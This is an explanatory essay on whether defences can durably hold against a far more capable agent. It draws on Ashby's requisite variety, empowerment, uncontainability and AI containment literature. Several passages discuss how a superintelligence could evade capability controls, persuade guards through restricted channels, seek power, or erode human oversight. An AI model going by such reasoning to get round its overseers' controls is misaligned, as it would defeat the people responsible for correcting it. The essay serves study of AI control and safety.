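# Can a weaker party stay safe from a far more capable agent? Defence, destruction and accepted vulnerability

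## The argument that no defence lasts against a far more capable agent

Theorists of war have long asked whether a weaker party can stay safe from a far more capable agent. The question has arisen more recently in computer security, the study of artificial intelligence and cybernetics, which is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. One answer is that the weaker party cannot stay safe for ever by defence alone. An *agent* here is anything that chooses actions to bring about outcomes, such as a person, a state, an animal or a machine.

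Someone who wants to fence bears out of an orchard can list what a bear might do: push the fence, climb it, dig under it or bite through it. Steel posts, deep footings and an electric wire protect against all of these, with some margin for an unusually large or clever bear. The list hardly changes from one century to the next, so the fence will work for as long as someone maintains it. But it will not keep out people, who can cut the wire, switch off the current, bring a ladder, forge a letter from the landowner, bribe the caretaker or buy the orchard. More steel helps against only one or two of these methods.

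A bear defending its den against people is in an even worse position. Charging and biting are useless against a rifle fired from three hundred metres, a tranquilliser dart, or a decision made far away to flood the valley. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for advanced AI, traces human dominance to this kind of advantage over animals that are physically stronger but cognitively weaker. Its other cases include the British colonisation of Australia, where the settlers' advantage over Aboriginal communities lay in technology and organisation, so a conflict can be lopsided without either side having better minds.

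The party under threat is the *defender*. A *disturbance* is an event that would push the defender out of its safe range if nothing counteracted it. Storms and burglaries can both be disturbances, but a burglar chooses how to attack. A *durable defence* is one whose chance of ever failing stays below a bound set by the defender, however long it must hold. By this strict standard, a lock that will probably last twenty years is not durable, even though it may be all its owner needs. The *capability gap* between two parties is the difference in their *variety*, a term from cybernetics for the number of distinguishable effects a party can produce, counting only those it can use in the situation at hand.

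### The steps

With those terms, the argument runs as follows.

1. To do harm, an opponent needs only one effect that the defender has not prepared for.
2. An agent with much higher variety than the defender can produce such effects.
3. Given time, it will find one.
4. It will use that effect if it has reason to.

If all four hold, no defence will keep the defender safe for ever, so the defender must either destroy the stronger agent or accept being vulnerable to it.

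Premises 1 to 3 are about capability. Premise 4 is about motive.

The opening premise states a familiar asymmetry: the owner of the orchard has to close every way in, while a trespasser needs only one. But a defender can withstand an effect without having foreseen it. A thick stone wall stops kinds of objects that its builders never thought of. So "not prepared for" has to mean that nothing in the defence blocks the effect, which is much harder for the attacker to arrange than a surprise.

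It is easy to believe that people can use such effects against bears. The support is more speculative for minds more capable than human ones. tsvibt (2023) argues in *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* that a mind which grows beyond human activity uses skills and ideas that its observers do not share, and that each new idea it takes in can invalidate their predictions of its effects on the world. If that is right, a defender's list of threats goes out of date for reasons the defender cannot see.

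The third premise, about search, is the easiest to accept too quickly, because an opening may exist and never be found. Anyone can write down a rule that generates every combination of a lock, but if the lock has enough digits, nobody will live long enough to reach the right one. Meanwhile, the defender can inspect, repair and learn, so the stronger agent has to find openings faster than the defender closes them. It also has to be able to keep trying after a failure, which a burglar imprisoned after the first mistake cannot do.

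The premise about motive is only a conditional, which leaves a gap in the argument. The capability premises show that the stronger agent could get through, but whether it ever does depends on whether it ever has a reason to. If it never has one, the fence will stand for ever, but the orchard will be safe because of the agent's motives rather than the fence. The first conclusion is best read as a claim about what defence can achieve without relying on the opponent's motives. A defender who does rely on them needs some assurance that they will not change, and that the stronger agent will not come to want the land for something else.

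### Where the parts come from

The numbered argument is a reconstruction, and the writers who supplied its parts mostly had other aims. The mathematical core comes from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) by W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics. His theorem shows that the variety of a regulator's responses limits how far it can narrow the range of outcomes. The inventor Ray Kurzweil put the idea most bluntly. He wrote that no purely technical strategy will work against strong AI, because "greater intelligence will always find a way to circumvent measures" that a lesser intelligence has produced. This is the third premise with "always" added, and he gives no proof of that addition in the remark. His claim also covers only purely technical strategies, which leaves room for other kinds.

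Yampolskiy (2020) makes the fullest case for the first conclusion in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, which includes Kurzweil's remark among its epigraphs. He draws on several fields, including Ashby's cybernetics, to argue that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence (a system well beyond human ability) that keeps improving itself. He contrasts this with a tic-tac-toe program, which engineers can verify line by line and control completely. He also distinguishes capability control, which limits what a system can do by confining it or fitting an off switch, from motivational control, which shapes its goals. He reports general agreement that capability control is a temporary measure at best, which is close to saying that it offers no lasting defence.

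Yampolskiy concludes that AI can at best be made "safer", never 100 per cent safe, and he considers that insufficient when humanity's survival is at stake. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider argues that complete control is unattainable, defining it in similarly strict terms as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. Such results are weaker than they first appear, because a proof that nobody can reduce a risk to zero does not show that nobody could hold it below one in a million, which is all a durable defence requires. The same question arises for *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, in which Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue from the theory of computation.

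Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) comes nearer to the argument as a practical warning. Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, starts from a definition. Meaningful human control over a system, he holds, requires five things:

- comprehensibility, so that people can understand what the system is doing
- goal modification, the ability to change what it aims at
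- behavioural boundaries, limits that it stays within
- decision override, the power to reverse a particular choice
- emergency shutdown

Aguirre then gives three arguments that people could not keep this much control over a superintelligence. The first is that control puts people in conflict with something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and they lose whatever constraints they began with. The second is that even if the system's aims matched human ones perfectly, the difference in speed, complexity and depth of thought would still make control impossible or meaningless. The third is that the people who build such systems wear away their own controls, because companies race one another, economic pressure pushes them to delegate more and more decisions, and systems may spread on their own.

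Aguirre illustrates the effect of speed with a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the rate of the company, so that eight hours' sleep for the executive is 400 hours for the staff. Jack Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, writes in his newsletter *Import AI 435* that well-meaning employees would find ways to make decisions without someone who is hardly ever available, and the executive would lose authority without a rebellion. Clark found the analogy "quite persuasive". It fits Aguirre's earlier essay *Keep the Future Human*, which describes systems that could run hundreds of times faster than people and combine into aggregates more effective than any human group.

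Only the adversarial argument closely matches the numbered premises. The argument about speed applies more widely than they do because it does not require a hostile motive. But it shows less, because Aguirre's five requirements are for control over a system, and a defender may only want to be safe from it. The orchard fence keeps the apples safe without letting its owner change a bear's goals or overrule its decisions. Aguirre also does not rule out control in principle. He says it might be possible through formally verified systems (systems whose properties engineers have proved mathematically), developed with extreme care and expanded gradually, though this would mean reversing almost all current practice. He advocates no policy in the paper, so he does not draw the second conclusion.

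A short model of conflict comes closest to that second conclusion. In *Diagonalization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, habryka (2025) calls one agent "strictly more competent" than another if it can, with little effort, predict everything the other will do, including how the other will react to being predicted. Two agents cannot both predict each other in this way, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it, without end. The stronger agent can therefore treat the weaker one as part of its environment and search for the action that produces the best result once the weaker one has responded. The weaker agent is left with a minimax strategy, which means assuming that its opponent will play perfectly and choosing the move whose worst outcome is least bad.

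Real opponents fall short of this, and habryka considers how the weaker side could take advantage of that. To exploit someone, an adversary must gather information about them, build a model and run it, and then find inputs that reliably produce the behaviour it wants. The target can shut off channels that the adversary controls, remove hostile agents from its surroundings, or act erratically so that each prediction takes more effort. Habryka mentions destroying the stronger agent only in a footnote, as something the post's model does not cover. The post therefore contains both halves of the dilemma without stating it. Habryka concedes that the definition of competence is extreme and that he does not yet know how to relax it.

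### The main doubts

A weaker player can sometimes do well enough with a minimax strategy, which limits the worst result any opponent can force. A careful child can draw at noughts and crosses against any opponent, even one who foresees every move. Such defences do not depend on matching the opponent's range of action. In the RAND report *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose looking for them in the limits that computation, information theory and physics place on everyone. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and do not claim that perfect defence is possible. They expect good safeguards to make an attacker use up time, computing power and energy, and to raise the odds that someone notices. This weakens the claim that a stronger agent will find a way through "given time", because the time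 might be very long, but it does not by itself show that any defence can last for ever.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the form of such arguments. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he points out that calling a problem unsolvable is a claim about every approach that anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample refutes it. He also says that "impossible" can mean either that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms or that "I can't see any way to do that". Kurzweil's remark is a claim of impossibility in the second sense. Yudkowsky was writing about whether people could build a friendly AI, which concerns the AI's motives more than defences against it, but his warning applies to both.

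The premise about motive is also disputed. Many writers on AI risk hold that power is useful for almost any goal, so a highly capable system will tend to seek it at human expense. Thorstad questions this inference in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to predict that an artificial general intelligence whose goals differ from human ones would probably cooperate with people or keep away from them. But its reasoning concerns agents that are "mutually-powerful", a description that fits less well as the capability gap widens.

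The choice between destruction and vulnerability may leave out other options. A defender who can still decline to create a much stronger agent has more options than one who already faces it. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) models an AI with a modest goal, such as making paperclips, that can switch on a second AI whose only aim is to accumulate power. The second AI would put every resource into its own growth and return none, so the first, foreseeing this, leaves it off. In the model, the first AI foresees the outcome exactly and holds the only switch, whereas in a race between companies, one company's refusal leaves the others free to go ahead. Delay is another option. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes putting off superintelligence until 2040 so that the world has time to prepare, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026). A defender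 may also have allies, and habryka notes that his model has no room for them, though agreements with friendly third parties such as auditors are among the best strategies in practice.

A defender of the dilemma can reply that, once a stronger agent exists, all these courses are forms of accepted vulnerability. That keeps the choice two-way, but it makes accepted vulnerability a very broad category. Bears in a national park and bears in a valley that a company is about to flood are equally unable to stop people from killing them, but the bears in the park have much better prospects. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI systems around them. The paper adds that control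 comes at different levels, so losing it at a less crucial level need not mean losing it at higher ones.

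## What variety measures: states, effects and novelty

The argument compares two agents by their variety, which Ashby defined as either the number of distinct elements in a set or the base-2 logarithm of that number. The set might contain a machine's states, the inputs it can receive or the outputs it can produce. A burglar with eight equally available ways into a house has a variety of eight, or log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Three yes-or-no questions are therefore enough to identify which way in the burglar has chosen, such as whether it is upstairs, whether it is at the front and whether it is a window. Each doubling of the number of options adds one bit, so an agent with ten more bits than another has about a thousand times as many options.

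Variety depends on the observer. A householder may treat every burglary through a broken window as the same kind, while a glazier can distinguish twenty. Ashby warned that variety may not be well defined until someone specifies the observer and how finely they can discriminate. Coarse distinctions can hide important differences. The management theorist Stafford Beer pointed out that a hospital tracking only its patients' average temperature would miss the one patient with a fever. Variety also changes as the observer learns. The cybernetician Gordon Pask described an observer who is uncertain about a system at first and gets better at predicting it. Once the observer can predict a machine perfectly, it has no variety left for them, although the machine itself has not changed.

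If some options are likelier than others, the usual measure is entropy, which comes from Claude Shannon's theory of information:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of an option, and the sum runs over all the options. Suppose the burglar uses the front door half the time, the back door a quarter of the time, a side window an eighth, the cellar a sixteenth, and each of the other four ways one time in sixty-four. The entropy is 2 bits instead of 3, because the burglar's choice is easier to predict. This should not reassure the householder much, because entropy describes the burglar's habits, and the burglar can change them as soon as somebody bolts the front door. The logarithm of the number of options is the highest entropy the burglar could reach by changing habits, so it is the more cautious measure against an opponent who can choose.

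Both measures score noise far too highly. A screen of 1,000 dots, each black or white at random, can show 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, so its variety is 1,000 bits. This is far more variety than a burglar has, even though none of the patterns can open a door.

### Variety that an agent can use

One way to exclude useless states is to ask what a system does with its capacities. Chin and colleagues separate intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do. They imagine a heating system that is strong enough for a blizzard but never runs at full power because of how someone configured it. Sensing matters too, since a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year will not keep a room comfortable, however good the boiler is.

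The word "will" is a problem when the system is an opponent, because what an opponent will do depends partly on what it wants, and capability and motive are separate premises in the argument. A defender does better to ask what the opponent could do to affect the matter at hand, given what it can sense and how well it can choose. By this measure, a thief who doesn't know about an orchard's back gate has less effective variety than one who does, even if neither wants the apples.

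Chin and colleagues also argue that variety and goals affect each other. A delivery company that imposes strict rules on its drivers brings their goals closer to its own but leaves them less able to respond to surprises. Extra variety also puts new goals within reach, as when people who become rich start to pursue things they could not have considered before. If the same holds for an opponent that is becoming more capable, its present goals are weaker evidence of what it will want later.

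Variety also depends on scale. Norman and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Special Operations Forces*, extended Ashby's idea to systems that face small and large disturbances at once. A system of N independent parts, where part i can take nᵢ states, has n₁ × n₂ × … × n_N states. Any coordination between the parts reduces that number, but a large effect requires it. Ten people who can each push a boulder left or right have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, or 10 bits. The boulder will move only if nearly all of them push the same way, so at the scale of the boulder they have two useful effects, or 1 bit.

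Norman and Bar-Yam plot variety against scale in what they call a complexity profile. Independent parts have the most variety at the finest scale, but their behaviour averages out at larger ones. This is why the random screen has 1,000 bits at the scale of a dot and almost none at the scale of a door. By contrast, the atoms of a thrown baseball all move together, so the path of one is enough to work out the paths of the rest. Living bodies use both arrangements, since muscles cannot kill a bacterium without destroying healthy tissue and the immune system cannot catch a ball.

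A claim of "higher variety" is therefore incomplete unless the scale is given. A conventional army can far outmatch a band of insurgents in open battle and still do badly in a village, where telling friend from enemy depends on details that get lost as reports pass up the chain of command. Norman and Bar-Yam argue for small, semi-independent special forces on these grounds. A weaker party may therefore have the advantage at some scales. But the trade-off applies to a fixed set of parts, and an opponent that can acquire more parts may gain at every scale.

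### Empowerment

The most exact attempt to measure usable options is *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. In *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani motivate it by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because they prefer to keep their options open. Empowerment quantifies this preference without reference to any particular goal, by measuring how much an agent's actions could affect what it senses later. The same measure applies to money in a bank account, social rank among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium.

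Formally, empowerment is a channel capacity, the largest amount of information that a channel can carry. The channel here runs through the world, from the agent's actions A₁ to Aₙ to its later observation S:

E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; S)

The maximum is over every probability distribution the agent could use to pick its actions. The term I is the *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the observation: I(A ; S) = H(S) − H(S | A). The measure describes potential influence, because the agent need not use the distribution that reaches the maximum.

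Suppose a control panel has eight buttons, and each one opens a different gate. Someone at the panel who can see the gates has an empowerment of 3 bits. If each button is equally likely to open its own gate or the next one round, each press leaves one bit of uncertainty about which gate opens, and empowerment falls to 2 bits. If every button opens a gate at random, H(S) is still 3 bits, but so is H(S | A), so empowerment is zero and noise no longer adds to the score. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the general range, from zero bits when actions do nothing to log₂ N bits when an agent can reliably bring about any of N distinguishable states.

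The measure leaves out effects that the agent cannot perceive, which matters in a conflict. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but has no sensor for the box's position. Leaving out such effects is reasonable when designing robots, but a defender must also consider harm that the opponent never notices, such as poison running off a distant field. A defender should therefore measure the channel from the opponent's actions to the defender's own situation.

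The original definition also has the agent fix its whole sequence of actions in advance. According to *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), Capdepuy extended the definition in 2011 to agents that respond to events as they unfold, which is closer to how a thief works. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent formula does not extend directly to several interacting agents. One can calculate a thief's empowerment against a guard who keeps to a known routine, but it changes when the guard's routine changes, so no single score holds against every defence.

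The most serious difficulty is that an agent can have perfect control over things that are of no use to it. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) note that empowerment in their deterministic examples is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable courses that events can take. That number is Ashby's count, restricted to what the agent can bring about. They then construct cases in which an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment gives that person enormous influence over things that matter to none of their possible goals, when it could have let them achieve every one. Similarly, someone who can arrange a million pebbles in any pattern has vast empowerment, even if a fence keeps them from the apples they want.

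Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure of power by Heitzig and Potham that starts from a list of goals. For each goal g, it takes the probability C(g) that the agent would attain that goal if it tried, and combines them as

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where ζ is at least 1, and a larger value gives more weight to goals the agent could attain reliably. If a defender lists four harms, and an opponent could certainly cause two of them and could never cause the others, the score is log₂ 2 = 1 bit whatever ζ is. The pebble arranger can cause none, and scores minus infinity. The choice of measure has practical consequences. In simulations of random one-step environments, empowerment, this measure of power and a third one agreed on which state was best only about as often as a coin flip.

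Harms are much easier to list than the methods of causing them. The orchard's owner doesn't need to know how anyone might take the apples to know that losing them would be bad. But C(g) depends on the methods, including those the owner has never heard of.

### Novel effects

The capability gap is a difference between two amounts, so it does not show whether the two parties can do the same things. A thief might know a thousand ways to cut a fence wire that all set off the same alarm. Another might have only one action, which he can take or not take (a variety of 1 bit), and succeed because the alarm does not detect it. The argument therefore requires comparing the effects themselves.

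Let E be the effects the opponent can achieve, F those the defender has foreseen, and R those the defence would stop. The opponent's novel effects are those in E but in neither F nor R.

| What the thief can do | Foreseen | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the wire | yes | yes |
| Switch off the current | yes | yes |
| Climb in with a ladder | yes | yes |
| Forge a letter from the landowner | yes | yes |
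| Bribe the caretaker | yes | no |
| Tunnel under the fence | no | yes |
| Pick the fruit with a drone | no | no |
| Buy up the owner's debts and take the land | no | no |

The drone and the debts are novel effects. The tunnel is not, because the deep footings the owner put in against bears happen to stop it. The bribe is not novel either, but it would still work, so the thief has three ways to get the apples: the drone, the debts and the bribe. Novelty is therefore only part of what makes a defender unsafe. A bear that has learned to fear rifles still can't do anything about them. Novel effects pose a special problem because nobody is working on a defence against them. The owner can pay the caretaker more or hire a second one, but has no reason to start worrying about drones.

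An agent is *uncontainable* when a defender cannot list everything it might do. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, takes as its standard case an agent that is unpredictable because it is smarter than its observer. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well by making those moves. An agent that is less competent overall can also be uncontainable if it searches among possibilities that people rarely consider. Uncontainability also depends on the setting. A machine playing noughts and crosses has no surprising moves on the board, but it would have far more options if it could pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

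Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* states that uncontainability becomes likely only in *rich* domains, where more computing power keeps producing better solutions. A problem with a single solution is not rich if wrong attempts give no clue to it, as with a combination lock that responds the same way to every wrong number. A far more capable agent may do no better at such a problem than a person.

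*Strong uncontainability* goes further because the agent uses facts that the observer does not have. Someone in the 10th century could understand a plan to cool a house by running river water through it, but would have no reason to think that an air conditioner cooled anything, even after seeing its blueprint. *Strong uncontainability* explains that they would first need to know how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. This is worse for a defender than an incomplete list, because the defender could read the opponent's stolen plans and still see no threat.

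People can reasonably disagree about how often one agent stands in this relation to another. *Strong uncontainability* gives two reasons to expect it: some domains, such as human psychology, are complicated and poorly understood, and earlier generations who thought they knew the limits of the possible were wrong. There are also reasons to expect limits. Chemists know the rules of chemistry well enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, can turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. And if faster-than-light travel were possible, the absence of visitors from other stars would be harder to explain, though this is weak evidence. So an agent can be strongly uncontainable in one domain and easy to contain in another, and the second premise of the argument needs to hold only in a domain where the defender can be harmed.

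### Minds that keep having new ideas

The table treats the opponent's options as fixed, but minds learn. *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty* (tsvibt, 2023) uses "novelty" to mean understanding that a mind acquires, which is a property of the mind and not yet an effect on anyone else. It sorts novelty by how it fits with what the mind already has, using language as an analogy. Some novelty fits into the existing system, like a new word. Some forms its own subsystem, like scientific jargon, and some stays outside, like a foreign language that speakers have merely encountered. "Diasystemic" novelty cuts across the whole system, as a change in grammar does.

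A change in grammar causes an observer the most trouble, because it alters parts of the mind that the observer thought they understood. tsvibt compares this to code whose behaviour changes because someone has altered a function that it calls. In another example, a client knows that a plumber can replace a shutoff valve but cannot soundproof a room, without knowing how plumbing works. That knowledge is enough until the plumber learns something that combines with the old skills. A defender might similarly worry that one new idea could turn several familiar, harmless abilities into a novel effect.

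*Ah Motiva 2* (tsvibt, 2025) gives the example of a parliament facing a technology it cannot understand. The parliament's procedures seem complete to its members because they can deal with any matter a member raises. But if power moves to people who use the technology, the parliament may lose its position without anyone attacking it. The technology might even be a new way of thinking, and a police force set up to suppress it would have to understand it well enough to recognise it.

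Unpredictable steps can still lead to a predictable result. tsvibt concedes that Garry Kasparov's understanding of a chess position keeps changing as he thinks, yet a spectator who cannot follow his thinking can guess that he will win. A defender may likewise be able to make some reliable predictions about where an inventive agent will end up. How much this reassures the defender depends on the result, since knowing that Kasparov will win does little to help his opponent.

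### Speed, force and intelligence

People often confuse variety with other advantages, such as force. A flood has great force but only a few effects, and a town can prepare for all of them with a high enough wall, whereas a locksmith has little force but many ways through doors. Chin and colleagues count power and timing as dimensions of variety, since a heater that is too weak or too slow will fail in a blizzard. This is compatible with distinguishing variety from force and speed if those matter through the effects they make possible. For example, a heater that is too weak or too slow cannot produce the effect "warm room by tonight" in January.

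Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that an agent choosing among |A| actions at each of T steps has an empowerment of at most T log₂ |A| bits. Speed raises this limit, so an agent that acts ten times as often has a limit ten times as high over the same hour. Its empowerment increases only if the extra actions have different effects, which repeating the same push on a locked gate does not.

Intelligence is the ability to find and choose effects. A brilliant prisoner with no visitors has few effects to choose from, and a large, badly run organisation may have thousands but choose poorly. Intelligence usually raises effective variety, because an agent has to find an option before it can use it. But a defender can also face novel effects from an opponent that isn't especially intelligent, as with Arbital's less competent but unpredictable machine.

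### Estimating novelty in advance

People cannot list the effects they have not foreseen, but they can sometimes estimate how common those effects are. The mathematician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a company has recorded 200 attacks on its computers and sorted them by kind, and 12 of the attacks are each the only one of its kind. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next attack will be of a new kind is 12/200, or 6 per cent.

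Each of the 12 attacks whose kind appears only once would have surprised someone who had seen only the other 199. So if the next attack comes from the same source in the same way, its chance of being a surprise is about 12 in 200. If pᵢ is the probability of kind i, the chance that the nth attack is of a kind missing from the earlier ones is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once in n attacks is n times that sum, so we can estimate the chance by dividing the observed number by n, without knowing any of the pᵢ.

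The estimate depends on how the company sorts its records, which is Ashby's point about the observer again. If analysts count attacks at different minutes as different kinds, all 200 may be unique and the estimate is 100 per cent, but if they file everything under "intrusion", it is zero. The method also leaves out how bad a new kind of attack would be. Within those limits, it works well for accidents and reasonably well for unconnected petty criminals whose methods change slowly.

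The estimate fails against an opponent who decides what to reveal. A single attacker with fifty methods might use five of them, forty times each. The company would then have records of 200 attacks and no kind that appears only once, so it would estimate a zero chance that the next attack will be new. In fact the attacker has forty-five methods in reserve and can use a new one at any time. Holding methods back makes sense if each one works only until the defender has seen it, because the attacker can save the best for a target that is worth losing them. The attacker could also make the estimate too high by staging dozens of harmless attacks, each of a different kind, so that the company wastes money preparing for more. Collecting more records solves neither problem, because the estimate is valid only if past and future attacks come from the same distribution, which the attacker controls. Hiring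 testers to break in has a similar weakness, because it reveals only the methods the testers can think of.

An upper limit on variety is easier to get, because it can come from the opponent's surroundings instead of its mind. A prisoner who may answer one yes-or-no question a day for ten days can give at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences of answers, however clever they are. But this limits only the number of possible messages, and a single false "yes" could still persuade a guard to open the gate. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether restricting an AI's channels in this way could keep human psychology out of its reach. It asks whether the most confidence anyone could reasonably have in such a confinement, under the best conditions, is closer to 20 or 80 per cent.

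## What the theorems on regulation and containment prove

The argument's second premise is that an agent with much higher variety can produce effects the defence does not block. The mathematical support for this premise starts with Ashby's law of requisite variety. Ashby derived the law from a simple game, and the derivation shows what must be true of the world for the law to apply.

### Ashby's table game

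Two players look at the same table. The opponent picks a row, which stands for a disturbance. The defender sees that choice and then picks a column, which stands for a response. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | b | a | c |
| Disturbance 2 | a | c | b |
| Disturbance 3 | c | b | a |

A defender who wants outcome a can always get it by answering disturbance 1 with response 2, disturbance 2 with response 1 and disturbance 3 with response 3. With the same table, the defender can instead force b every time, or c. But if the defender loses response 3, no single outcome is available against all three disturbances, so the opponent can bring about at least two different outcomes over repeated games. If only response 1 is left, the opponent determines the outcome by choosing the disturbance.

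No outcome repeats within a column, so each response can produce a given outcome against only one disturbance. A defender with c responses can therefore produce that outcome against at most c disturbances. With r disturbances, the defender must accept at least r/c different outcomes.

With 64 disturbances and 8 responses, that makes at least 8 outcomes, however skilfully the defender plays. Getting down to 4 would take 16 responses, and getting down to one would take 64. These are minimums, and an unfavourable table can leave the defender with more. Ashby summed the law up as "only variety can destroy variety". Measuring variety in logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

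V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

In the example, 6 bits minus 3 bits leaves 3 bits, or 8 outcomes.

The entropy version allows for disturbances that are not equally likely. Let D be the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome, and let H(E | R) be the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who knows the response. The condition on the columns becomes H(E | R) ≥ H(D | R), which means that once the response is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Then

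H(D) + H(R | D) = H(R) + H(D | R) ≤ H(R) + H(E | R) ≤ H(R) + H(E)

The equality holds because both sides measure the uncertainty about D and R together. The first inequality is the condition on the columns, and the second holds because knowing the response cannot, on average, make the outcome more uncertain. Rearranging gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R | D)]

The part in brackets is the mutual information between disturbance and response. So when the condition holds, the defender can reduce the uncertainty in the outcomes by at most the amount of information its responses carry about the disturbances, which is zero if it responds at random.

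For this reason Ashby treated a regulator as a communication channel. In one of his exercises, a general receives intelligence from 10 signallers, each sending 60 letters a minute for 8 hours a day at 2 bits a letter, or 576,000 bits a day in total. He can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for 12 hours a day, or 360,000 bits. If the enemy's manoeuvres have more than 360,000 bits of variety a day, and each needs its own reply, even a brilliant general cannot counter them all.

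Ashby's law is a theorem about how letters can be arranged in a table, so no invention can overturn it, and Ashby stressed that it doesn't depend on experiment. But the law doesn't specify which table a particular defender faces. That depends on fences, weapons, bodies and everything else that turns a disturbance and a response into an outcome. It also doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, so an orchard owner who must accept 8 different outcomes has nothing to fear if all 8 leave the apples on the trees.

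### When one response answers many disturbances

The law depends heavily on the condition that no outcome repeats within a column, which means that a response that produces the safe outcome against one disturbance must produce a different outcome against every other. Ashby's example of active defence, a fencer without armour who has to meet each thrust with the right parry, roughly fits this condition. A breastplate stops many different thrusts, so its column would repeat the outcome "unhurt".

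Ashby extended the law to cover such cases. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, each response can produce it against k disturbances, and the minimum number of outcomes falls to r/(ck). In logarithms:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − log₂ k

Suppose each of the 8 responses can give the safe outcome against up to 16 of the 64 disturbances, so k = 16. The formula then gives a minimum of 64/(8 × 16) = 1/2 outcomes. There is always at least one outcome, so the law no longer excludes full protection. This is already true at k = 8, where the minimum is exactly one.

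Another of Ashby's tables has five disturbances and only four responses, yet the defender can force outcome a every time, because a appears in every row. The defender cannot get b against one of the disturbances and can never get c. If a is the safe outcome, this defender is safe despite having little control. Ashby defined complete control as the ability to force any outcome that someone names.

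The law is often stated more strongly, as the claim that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, write that this version "does not hold in general" because it ignores buffering, by which they mean reductions in variety that happen without an active response. Their example is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements. It still copes with many kinds of poison and food, because blind movement is normally enough to carry it somewhere better. But a method that normally works meets a lower standard than durability, and the bacterium does not face an opponent who puts poison wherever it is likely to go next.

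The stronger form also appears in technical work. Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022), in *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, apply the law to the engineering of AI. They write the minimum variety of outcomes as

max{V(disturbances) − V(responses), 0}

and infer that a regulator can fully determine outcomes only if its variety at least equals that of the disturbances. The inference follows from the formula, but the formula has no term for buffering.

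A more direct approach drops the condition on columns and lists, for each disturbance, the responses that would keep the defender safe. A set of responses is sufficient if it includes at least one response from each disturbance's list. The requisite variety of the disturbances is the size of the smallest sufficient set.

Suppose the defender again faces 64 disturbances and has eight responses, each of which answers exactly 16 of them. Answering all 64 takes at least four responses, and four are enough if they don't overlap. But if all eight answer the same 16 disturbances, the other 48 get through. Ashby's extended formula gives the same figure in both cases because it includes how many disturbances each response can answer but not how much the responses overlap.

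If even one disturbance has an empty list, no set of responses is sufficient, and doubling the number of responses by adding more of the same kind doesn't help. A list may also contain a response that the defender doesn't know about. The orchard's owner could have stopped the fruit-picking drone with netting, but didn't because nobody had thought of drones. This problem doesn't arise in Ashby's game because both players can see the whole table.

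### Human oversight and more capable systems

The covering version gives a way to think about people who oversee a growing AI system. Suppose the system reports truthfully, recognises every potential problem and refers each decision it is unsure about to its overseers. Each referral is a disturbance that needs a suitable answer in time. Four things could happen:

- The referrals outgrow what people can think through, and they lose control even though the system wants them to keep it.
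- People increase their own mental capacity fast enough to keep up.
- The number of decisions that matter stays roughly constant while the system grows.
- People need to explain what they want only once, over a limited period, and the system can then manage without further answers.

The fourth possibility depends on how much has to be explained, which could be fairly little if the system's concepts resemble human ones. Otherwise the explanation could take about as much information as an emulation of a human brain, and the system might have to consult simulated people about every major decision.

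The third would take a lot of luck if each decision needed its own answer. But overseers can also issue rules, and a rule such as "never spend more than £1,000 without asking" covers thousands of cases at once, much as a wall does. A rule can still permit a harmful case because nobody thought of it.

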